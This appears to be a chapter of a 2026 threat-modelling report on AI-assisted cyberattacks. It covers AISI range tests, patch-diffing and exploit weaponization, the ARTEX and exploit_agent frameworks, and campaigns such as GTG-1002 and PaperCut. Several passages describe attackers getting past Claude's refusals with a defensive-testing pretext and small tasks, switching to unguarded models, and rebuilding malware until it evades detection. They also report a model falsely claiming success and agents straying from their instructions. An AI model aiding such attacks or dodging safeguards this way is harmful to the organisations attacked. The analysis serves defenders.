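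The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could indeed improve performance. But the findings are a floor only for the conditions of the test. Because of the router error, the runs don't establish even a minimum ability to enter such a network from outside, and because there were no defenders, they don't establish a minimum ability to stay hidden in one. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the main question for the Northmere crew.

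Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. This judgement relies on what the NCSC knows about real companies as well as on the range results. He does not treat the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

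### More networks, and networks with defenders

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If experts have to build every range by hand, evaluators will have only a few, and a model's score may depend heavily on the peculiarities of one network. *RangeFactory* (2026) uses AI agents to combine existing single-flaw exercises into larger networks and check that an attack on each is possible. The resulting benchmark has 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains. In tests in August 2026, frontier models were substantially better at breaking into the first machines than at continuing through the network. This finding agrees with the early results from The Last Ones but predates the results from Zero Energy.

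A model can also sometimes succeed by exploiting the test, and adding more networks wouldn't solve this. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a range has no planted route, it can be hard to say what counts as cheating. The router error in Zero Energy was a mistake by the range's builders, but in a real company it would be a legitimate target for an attacker. Evaluators therefore have to read the run records as well as count the successes.

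The most important limitation of the Zero Energy range is that it has no defenders. Irregular's tests suggest that stealth has improved much less than other skills. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on Irregular's evasion challenges rose only from 51 to 52 per cent, while the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 to 100 per cent. Yet Astra solved Zero Energy in every attempt, and Sol never did. The improvement seems to have come from abilities that help in the range, such as research and persistence, rather than from better stealth.

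*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes using AI agents as defenders that monitor the network, strengthen it and respond to intrusions during an attack. It reports that in ranges without such defenders, attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the scenario. Adding defenders would penalise each retry, as in the lower rows of the detection table. Better models would improve both attack and defence, so such a range might also stay useful for longer than Zero Energy did. However, its results would depend on which model was defending, and their relevance to real attacks would depend on how many companies had comparable defences.

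## How exploits are weaponized

*Weaponization* is turning knowledge of a flaw into a reliable, packaged means of attack. An exploit that works once in a laboratory is of limited use to a criminal. A gang that wants to rob forty haulage firms needs an exploit that works on servers the gang has never seen, installs software it can use, and can run again the next day without a specialist.

### Two meanings of the word

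In Lockheed Martin's Kill Chain, weaponization means combining an existing exploit with a remote-control program, and it happens before the attacker exploits the victim's machine.

People who assess AI often use "weaponize" more broadly. Google's analysts wrote that attackers may be using AI "to rapidly weaponize n-days", as quoted in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026). Their use of the word includes studying the patch and writing the exploit. In this sense, weaponization can begin after someone has exploited the flaw, for example after a researcher has broken into a test machine to prove it was possible.

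A claim that a model can "weaponize" flaws is therefore ambiguous. Attackers have had tools for years that attach a ready-made payload to someone else's exploit, but getting from a patch to a dependable attack used to take a specialist. The broader meaning covers all of these stages:

| Stage | What the attacker has at the end of it |
|---|---|
| Known flaw | The location of the flaw and an idea of what it allows |
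| Proof of concept | A demonstration that triggers the flaw on a test machine |
| Reliable exploit | An exploit that works on most machines with the flaw |
| Packaging | An exploit joined to a payload (the Kill Chain's "weaponization") |
| Delivery | A package that has reached a victim |
| Automated reuse | Software that repeats the attack on many victims |

Attackers don't have to start at the top. A gang that buys a reliable exploit has paid someone else to do the early stages.

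### What a patch gives away

When the maker of Harrow's remote-access server released its fix, it also showed attackers where the flaw was, because anyone could compare the old and new versions of the program and see which lines had changed.

Comparing the software before and after an update takes skill because the update may change thousands of lines for unrelated reasons. The analyst has to find the few changes that fix a vulnerability, then work out how an attacker could exploit it. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google says attackers now use AI for this slow work. The task suits a model better than hunting for zero-days because there is much less to read, mainly the two versions and the developer's notes on what changed.

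An attacker exploiting an n-day also knows that there is a flaw to find. Liu and colleagues criticised capture-the-flag tests for giving models the same assurance, which makes the tests unrealistic for zero-day discovery but fairly realistic for n-day work. An attacker who can get the vulnerable version can often run it privately and try exploits on it, so the model gets immediate feedback on each attempt.

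Software makers can't give a patch to every customer and keep it secret from attackers, so the main defence at this stage is to install it. This is difficult because there are so many patches. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Google figures showing that the number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year, so a company that patched in random order would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that nobody was known to be attacking.

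Defenders can set priorities using the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American government's cyber security agency. ENTER.CO's *Ataques con agentes de IA* explains that CISA adds a flaw only if it has reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to recommend. The catalogue therefore filters out most of the 430 unexploited flaws, but it can't include a flaw until attackers have started using it. Waiting for an entry may be too slow for software that faces the internet.

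Defenders' use of AI adds to the supply of n-days. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers pointing their AI tools at the most sensitive software. Finding such flaws is still worthwhile, but customers benefit only once they install the fix, and until then the disclosures give attackers better flaws to target.

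### From a demonstration to a working package

A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, often by making the program crash or do something harmless. To write one, an attacker has to construct an input that gets past the program's other checks and reaches the flawed code. Language models can quickly write a proof of concept that looks right but may not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed proofs of concept appeared online. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

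False proofs of concept still take up defenders' time. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the security community had to check each one, since a single working exploit would have made the patch urgent. Defenders can use a working proof of concept too, either to test their own servers or to write a temporary firewall rule while they prepare to install the patch.

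An exploit that works on the attacker's test machine may be unreliable against Harrow's server, which may run a different version of the program or have different settings. Some flaws behave the same way everywhere, such as those that let an outsider pass commands straight to the operating system. With others, the attacker has to guess how the program has arranged its memory, and operating systems vary that arrangement to make guessing harder. A wrong guess crashes the service, so a company that investigates unexplained crashes may catch the attacker at this stage.

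AI's role in weaponizing exploits differs between tests and real attacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra built working exploit chains against a hardened browser. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the criminals' attack tools that Google has studied can all find and exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities". In at least one harder case, reported in May 2026, Google found a criminal's zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The criminal had planned to use it on many victims, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

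Next, the attacker adds a payload, which has to run on the victim's system, stay there and avoid security software that recognises known malicious files. Hutchins and colleagues expected defenders to benefit because attackers reuse their tools, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that newer attack tools use language models to write single-use payloads on demand. Defenders won't recognise these from a catalogue of earlier payloads. However, the software that orders and delivers the payloads stays much the same from one attack to the next, so defenders can look for its traffic. They can also stop servers from contacting unfamiliar addresses, which prevents many payloads from receiving commands.

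### Delivery and automated reuse

An attacker can deliver the package to an exposed server by sending it over the internet. Finding out which organisations have such a server is harder. In an August 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, attackers used language models to compile target lists and test the exploit, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. They went on to attack hundreds of organisations. Defenders can intervene by listing every system they expose, so that they can patch those systems, restrict access to them or take them offline.

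Repeating an attack across many targets used to require people to record which attempts had succeeded, work out why others had failed, and add new exploits as old ones stopped working. Software built around a language model can do much of this. Repetition also helps defenders, because the first victim to report an attack can tell other targets what to look for. But a warning that takes two days to circulate does little good if the software attacks every target within a day.

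### How much a faster exploit is worth

Attackers need a working exploit before too many customers have installed the patch. An invented example shows what they gain from speed. Suppose 10,000 servers have a flaw, and every week the owners of half the servers that are still open install the patch. After *t* days, the number still open is

10,000 × (½)^(t/7)

| Exploit ready after | Servers still open |
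|---|---|
| 1 day | 9,100 |
| 4 days | 6,700 |
| 14 days | 2,500 |
| 35 days | 310 |

An attacker who cuts the time needed to weaponize an exploit from 35 days to four has more than twenty times as many potential victims. Cutting it further, from four days to one, increases that number by only about a third.

This speed mostly harms companies that are fairly careful. A firm that installs every patch within a week is safe from an exploit that takes two weeks to build, but not from one that takes a day. Harrow's server, however, would have been open to the slower exploit as well after five weeks.

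Customers patch at an uneven rate. React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, became public in December 2025 with the highest possible severity score. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports that the number of vulnerable internet addresses fell from 77,664 to 28,964 in two days. At that pace the number halves every 34 hours, and an attacker with an exploit ready after one day would find more than four times as many vulnerable addresses as one who took four days.

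But attackers were exploiting React2Shell within hours of its disclosure, and The Hacker News doesn't attribute their speed to AI. Skilled people already exploited the most valuable flaws so quickly that a model could save them little time. Models may have a larger effect on flaws that those people never considered worth a week's work.

In the PaperCut case, AI probably did help the attackers move quickly. They combined two flaws, one of which let them skip the login. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports that four days after disclosure they appear to have used language models to develop and test the exploit before attacking on a large scale. Nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without a model, so the four days don't measure uplift.

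### What Google's monthly counts show

Google's overall counts give some support to the idea that attackers have gained most in exploiting n-days. Help Net Security reports that Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in 2025 (10.6 a month) and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (17.6 a month). Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. If all the others were n-days, these rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, accounting for four of the seven extra flaws a month. Zero-days grew more slowly but still made up over 60 per cent of the 2026 total.

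The average of 11 zero-days a month probably includes August, when the count jumped to 22. In that case, the other seven months averaged only about 9.4, and August alone accounted for more than half of the rise since 2025. Otto treats 11 as the average for the months before August, but that would mean zero-days account for most of the growth, which contradicts Google's suggestion that n-days do.

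None of these figures show whether attackers used AI. Attackers had about twice as many newly disclosed flaws to choose from in August as in January, which alone could have raised the count. TechRadar quotes Google's analysts as saying only that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on n-days than to discover zero-days.

### exploit_agent

Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 16 November 2026 gives more direct evidence, from a server that its operator had mistakenly left open to the internet. The server ran a system called exploit_agent, which connected several AI agents to language models, some from outside providers and some running locally.

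The system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after their makers announced patches. When it found a change that suggested a flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it without human approval. Help Net Security quotes Google as saying attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time."

The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. Some scripts guessed passwords, some installed *webshells* (hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server), and one removed webshells left by rival attackers. Records on the server suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google has not named the operator. The main clue to the operator's identity is a Russian comment in a settings file, which is weak evidence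 because comments are easy to copy or fake. The comment also describes exploit_agent as a "pilot", so the operator may still have been trying it out.

Otto describes the operation as the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, with no human at any stage. Google's quoted claim covers only finding the flaw and exploiting it. The server held scripts for later stages, but their presence doesn't establish that an AI agent decided when to use them. ENTER.CO also limits the lack of human intervention to the sequence from patch to attack.

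Google's own forecast also counts against the broader description. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months of the report, or between February and May 2027. This suggests Google does not think exploit_agent has already carried one out.

It is less clear how well the system worked. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attackers had automated exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the same finding to the magazine as an "attempted break-in". The stolen data proves that someone using the server had broken in somewhere, but they could have used the password-guessing scripts rather than exploit_agent. The system is good evidence that criminals have connected all the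 steps, but without a success rate it is hard to estimate how many companies it could breach.

### What changed between September and November

Google had been more cautious earlier in the year. In March, according to the Hindustan Times, Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches became the direct result of AI. On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on how attackers were moving from prompting towards autonomy. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) later summarised the report as saying that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to adopt agentic workflows. Google described the automation in November as a first, so it can't have identified a pipeline like exploit_agent by September.

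The September and November reports are ten weeks apart. Attackers may have made rapid progress in that time, or Google may have come across a kind of system that already existed. Google found exploit_agent because the operator failed to secure a server, and a more careful operator could have been running something similar for months. The capability therefore existed by the date of the discovery, but may have appeared earlier.

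The evidence of change is firmer for attackers' use of ready-made tools, which began before the September report. The FBI has traced malicious use of one tool, ARTEX, to August or earlier.

### What ARTEX and similar frameworks add

ARTEX is an *agentic offensive framework*, software that lets AI models plan and run attack tools over several stages with little human direction. Someone using the name "Autumn-27" released it on GitHub in July 2026 for the stated purpose of penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents turn it into commands and run them.

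In the experiment by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, chatbots answered small technical questions, but a person would still have had to know what to ask, run the answer and understand the result. A framework does these jobs itself. It divides the work among agents, reads the target's responses and changes its approach. According to Infosecurity Magazine, such frameworks cover stages from reconnaissance and initial access through lateral movement to the final objective. With one, the three fraudsters in the Northmere crew would mainly have to choose the hospitals and collect the money.

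On 13 November, the FBI warned organisations about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the bureau believes the tool lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and small groups run several campaigns at once. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also found ARTEX particularly effective against systems that companies neglect, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services.

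Many developers' safety frameworks are meant to catch this kind of help to novices. But the warning is based on attacks that investigators know about, and the three-hour figure describes the faster ones. The known users also include experienced groups, such as espionage teams linked to China. Measuring the uplift for beginners would require comparing what they achieve with and without ARTEX.

ARTEX has no language model of its own. It can connect to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and many others, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Those models were capable and cheap, and they had no observable safeguards against requests framed as penetration testing. If one developer's model starts refusing, an ARTEX user can switch to another without replacing the rest of the system. A refusal therefore hinders an attacker only to the extent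 that the refusing model is better than the best one that will still help.

A model may achieve much more inside a framework that retries failed steps and keeps track of findings than it does in a chat window. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from chat tests alone, and should also test the model in the best framework an attacker could download.

ARTEX's creator removed it from GitHub on 8 October, saying that it had been intended only for authorised testing, but copies continued to circulate, along with a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. NDTV Profit reports that researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes any panels that attackers hid.

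Attackers could use other frameworks instead. Help Net Security reports that they have used several, including CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI, and that at least one group linked to China was building its own.

### Speed at the expense of stealth

The frameworks mostly exploit weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix, such as missing patches and stolen passwords. According to Help Net Security, Google's analysts say the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" because they generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in code. Google has written detection rules for ARTEX, and iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that an independent researcher has released free ones.

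If ARTEX started attacking Harrow's network at two in the morning, it could have administrator rights before five. To respond to the noise the attack makes, Harrow would need a system that could cut off a suspicious machine automatically, or an outside firm on duty overnight. The FBI advises limiting how many requests a program can send to a company's services, which would slow the attack even if no one were awake.

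Frequent failure also matters less when attackers can try many targets. Vanderlee told Information Age that wider reach will probably make up for any fall in success rates. iAfrica reports that one Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or roughly one in 20. A team that carefully chose 20 targets and compromised one in five would have compromised only four. This approach works much less well for an attacker who wants one particular company, because failed attempts alert the company and the attacker has no other targets. Costello thinks well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations.

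Google expects the frameworks, which are noisy now, to become stealthier as the models and the software improve. Irregular's tests gave little sign of this up to GPT-6 Astra, whose success rate on evasion challenges was almost the same as its predecessor's. But attackers had little reason to work on stealth while speed was enough, so their early tools may not show what the models could do in a framework designed for stealth.

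### The NCSC's outlook to 2028

In 2025, the NCSC forecast that the gap between disclosure and attack would shrink over the period to 2027, Tech Monitor reported. PaperCut and exploit_agent fit that forecast and arrived before that period ended. The NCSC keeps to the same view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). It considers AI unlikely to change hostile groups' aims, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue them.

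The NCSC's outlook to 2028 focuses on attacks that exploit known flaws in legacy technology. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC considers such AI-assisted attacks "highly likely", whereas RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* uses "likely". British government intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" to mean 80 to 90 per cent. The NCSC has since published a longer assessment of trends to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. It bases its assessments partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't check all of the reasoning.

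Flaws in legacy technology are the extreme case of n-days. If the maker no longer issues patches, or the owner can't stop a water pump long enough to install one, a known flaw stays open for as long as the equipment runs. Attackers then benefit from being able to produce exploits with little effort for hundreds of obscure products that no specialist had found worth studying, not from producing an exploit in one day rather than thirty. Faster patching can't protect such equipment, so its owners have to keep attackers from reaching it.

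## Recorded campaigns compared with the threat models

Threat models for AI-assisted attacks include assumptions about how much skill an attacker needs, how often a person must intervene, whether the attack depends on new vulnerabilities, and how fast it can proceed. By late 2026, investigators had published enough detail about several real campaigns to check those assumptions.

### GTG-1002, stage by stage

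Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group"). The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at "a handful" of them.

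The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. Claude split each attack into small tasks and passed them to other instances of itself, while the framework tracked progress.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
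| Finding and testing flaws | Found flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Recorded the whole operation | Apparently handed access to other teams |

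Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and says in its web summary of the report that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report gives timings for two jobs. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the results. People therefore contributed about 1 to 14 per cent of the working time on each job.

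To get past Claude's refusals, the attackers claimed to be doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms and kept each task small enough to look innocent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's experiment with neutrally worded requests had already suggested that this would work. A developer who tests refusals one request at a time would miss an attack built like this. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

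Claude's errors also slowed the attackers down. Its reports included credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. False reports of success disrupt a long attack chain more than ordinary failures do, because a model won't retry a step that it has recorded as successful.

The campaign fits the prediction that AI would help skilled groups carry out more attacks at once. GTG-1002 was well resourced. It relied mostly on open-source tools and focused its own development on connecting them to Claude. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups can now "potentially" mount attacks on this scale, but GTG-1002 was not such a group. The report doesn't identify the flaws that Claude exploited, so readers can't tell from it whether any were zero-days.

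This campaign conflicts most clearly with Hutchins and colleagues' description of an intruder working by hand inside the network. Claude did that work, while people still decided whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal.

### The dispute over the evidence

Critics objected that Anthropic's report contains no *indicators of compromise*. These are traces of an attacker, such as internet addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can search for in their own records. Without them, outsiders could not look for further victims or test the attribution to China, which Anthropic makes with "high confidence" but does not explain.

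The objection is strong on attribution but weaker on whether Claude did the work, because Anthropic could examine the activity on its own service. It is harder to establish from that activity what happened inside the victims' networks, especially when the model overstated its results. Anthropic says it validated the break-ins but doesn't say how.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the tempo of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. These measures give far more weight to an agent trying hundreds of passwords than to a person choosing which ministry to attack.

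In its web summary, Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". A person couldn't work at even the lower rate, so the speed is still evidence of automation, but speed alone doesn't show how much judgement the model exercised.

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report includes indicators for several cases and notes that Microsoft had published its own account of one attacker's methods two months earlier. The indicators and Microsoft's account make the later cases easier to check, but they add no evidence about GTG-1002.

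### A credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems, probably for money. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign to steal other organisations' credentials. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours. AI agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed problems and switched between internet addresses to avoid being blocked.

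This case supports the assumption that AI can greatly reduce the time that preparation takes. In the Google survey of past attacks, preparation often took a large share of an expert's time. Here, an attacker built the tools and used them within a working day. A defender trying to detect the preparation would have had a few hours at most.

The six hours cover only part of the operation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker broke into the cloud systems before assembling the agents. The agents also followed "preconfigured" playbooks. If the attacker wrote these earlier or got them from someone else, the six hours exclude that preparation too. The playbooks also make it hard to judge how much skill the attacker needed, because they may have supplied some of the expertise.

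In the September report that described the operation, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, so it evidently didn't consider this operation fully autonomous.

### PaperCut

The timing of the attacks on PaperCut customers is known more precisely. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers through a network of internet sensors, had been tracking one of this attacker's addresses since early July. On the afternoon of 31 August, the attacker, probably a Russian speaker, opened an empty workspace, downloaded PaperCut's security advisory and the versions of the program from before and after the patch, and searched for published exploits.

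The attacker broke into a real server in Australia just under four hours after the workspace opened. The main campaign started the next morning with hundreds of AI agents, which got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September, the attacker had entered 440 servers belonging to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries.

Far fewer of these break-ins gave the attacker control of a whole network. GreyNoise counted the victims at each stage of the attack. A *domain administrator* (last row) controls an organisation's Windows accounts and machines.

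| What the attacker achieved | Victims | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Extracted secrets from the operating system or domain | 147 | 33% |
| Became domain administrator | 12 | 3% |

GreyNoise says the attacker had not followed up on every break-in, so the last row may overstate how hard lateral movement was. The attacker took over 12 networks, in between five and 144 minutes each. These networks were probably easier than the others. Some victims had not installed patches from 2021, and others ran PaperCut with administrator rights or on the server that controlled their accounts. The figures therefore don't show whether the agents could have taken over most of the other networks, or how long that would have taken.

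The attacker worked from a published patch, so this campaign supports the view that AI mainly speeds up attacks on known flaws. But SC Media reports that PaperCut's flaws were already under attack when the company released its patches on 27 August. A customer who installed the patch within three days would have escaped the 31 August campaign but might already have been breached by someone else.

A second investigation, Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, reached a similar view of the AI's role. It concludes that AI's strongest effect was to reduce the human effort needed to develop the exploit and manage hundreds of targets, and that the exploit technique was not new. The attacker's software could work on 200 targets at once and retry failed ones for up to 100 rounds. Google's November report also describes the campaign, but TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first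 fully autonomous cyberattack* traces Google's account to GreyNoise, so it isn't a third independent source.

The attacker also ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding software. The attack did not use OpenAI's models, so their refusals could not have stopped it. A threat model that treats a developer's software and its model as one product would not cover this combination.

The attacker did not fully control which victims the agents hit. The agents were supposed to avoid 28 countries, but GreyNoise's figures show 20 victims in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa. GreyNoise suspects that the agents strayed from their instructions, but it isn't certain why. Some errors could have come from a wrong entry in the database that the attacker used to match internet addresses to countries. In either case, a scenario that lists only the attacker's intended victims will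 leave out others who could be harmed.

### One hacktivist, 42 targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most informative cyber case for threat modelling is GTG-50029, because a single person attacked many targets and Anthropic gives the number of break-ins. In spring 2026, a French-speaking *hacktivist* (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked 42 targets among European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14.

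The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, and these included people's political opinions. Claude helped build a search engine that combined stolen data with earlier leaks and let any visitor look up people connected with the targeted movement by name. The attacker also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would let the attacker back in. The Northmere hospitals could let an intruder back in the same way if their recovery plan assumed that any surviving backup was safe to use.

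The hacktivist GTG-50029 is a counterexample to the assumption that small attackers will use only known flaws. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and used it successfully on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic also says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. Both claims can be true if the flaw was new but belonged to a familiar type.

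Another group in the report, GTG-10007, ran AI workflows around the clock to search security products and network equipment for flaws. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At least two members were undergraduates, so the group looks less like the well-funded teams that many threat models associate with zero-days. However, they were studying computing, and one had already interned at a security company.

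The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The hacktivist evidently did work that would once have needed a team, but they also designed a scanner for exposed keys and managed several AI agents. Anthropic doesn't establish what they could have done without Claude. The case is good evidence that an attack can need fewer people, but weaker evidence that novices can carry one out.

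Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, more closely resemble the Northmere crew. Anthropic says they often didn't understand the networks they had entered and left the details to the AI. In one case, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

A Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, undermines Hutchins and colleagues' assumption that attackers have to reuse their tools. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The operation also suggests that AI-assisted attackers don't have to be easy to notice. Defenders can still look for suspicious behaviour, which is harder to disguise by rebuilding the malware.

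People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. A developer that focused only on fully autonomous attacks would miss some of the most serious attacks.

### Bias in company threat reports

Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable or novel. This is sensible for a warning but makes the cases a poor basis for estimating risk. Suppose a company detects 200 campaigns, of which ten succeed, and publishes only five of the successes. Readers would see a success rate of 100%, when the rate among all detected campaigns was 5%.

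Each company also sees only part of an attack. Anthropic can observe what people do with Claude, but not what they do after switching to a DeepSeek model. Stolen API keys can also hide attackers, as in the hacktivist's case. Mandiant learns about attacks on organisations that call it in, while GreyNoise has a better view of attackers who scan the internet widely than of a spy who sends one careful email. Noisy campaigns are therefore probably overrepresented.

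Commercial interests can affect what these reports emphasize. WDBO reports that Anthropic was planning to go public when it published the September report. A claim that Claude can do most of the work in an espionage campaign is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also advertises the model's capability. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Their findings and Anthropic's may still be true, but technical evidence deserves more weight than words such as "unprecedented".

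An absence of recorded cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models and says their safeguards greatly limit harmful use. The safeguards may have worked, or Anthropic may have failed to recognise some misuse. The recorded campaigns used weaker models, so they may understate what attackers could do with the strongest ones.

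Broader samples, such as Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, help with some of these problems because they cover more than a few striking cases. Overlapping investigations also help. Blackpoint's report on PaperCut is valuable partly because the investigation began with suspicious activity on an affected server, not with GreyNoise's findings.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

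On 26 November 2026, an attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British state pensions and most working-age benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution, but payments continued.

*Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street's statement that day said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" this. The government did not say which agency had made the assessment, or whether AI had helped human attackers or carried out the attack itself.

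IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns that the assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Such a finding would rest on traces of the tools, like instructions to AI agents found on a server the attacker used, or a model provider's records that match events on the department's network. GreyNoise could describe the software, the model and the order of events in the PaperCut case, but the British government has published nothing comparable about the DWP attack.

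Speed is weak evidence of AI because ordinary attack software is fast too. Suppose investigators start with a 40 per cent chance that an attack of this kind used AI, and that 80 per cent of AI-assisted attacks are this fast, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Seeing a fast attack would raise that chance to 57 per cent, which is enough to justify looking for AI tools but not to confirm their use. The investigators may have better evidence than speed, but Burnham's answer included none.

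The timing makes the suspicion plausible. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, including some that used agentic offensive frameworks. The NCSC said these attacks still exploited old weaknesses, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is evidence of a general trend, but it can't show what happened on the department's network.

By 2 December, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had restored the online platform for Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* said there was no evidence of customer data loss and that the investigation was still active.

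## Recognising precursor activity

The PaperCut attacker spent almost four hours studying the flaw and looking for exploits before breaking into the first server. *Precursor activity* is observable behaviour like this that tends to come before an attack. Anyone who recognises it in time has a chance to prevent the attack.

The future victim rarely sees precursor activity. MITRE's *PRE Matrix* lists the ATT&CK techniques that take place outside the victim's systems, 12 for reconnaissance and nine for resource development. One of the nine, *Develop Capabilities* (2020), covers attackers who write their own malware and exploits. According to MITRE, a company's defences can't easily prevent this work, and much of it happens where the target can't see it. Harrow Freight can't know that a stranger is writing a program to attack its server.

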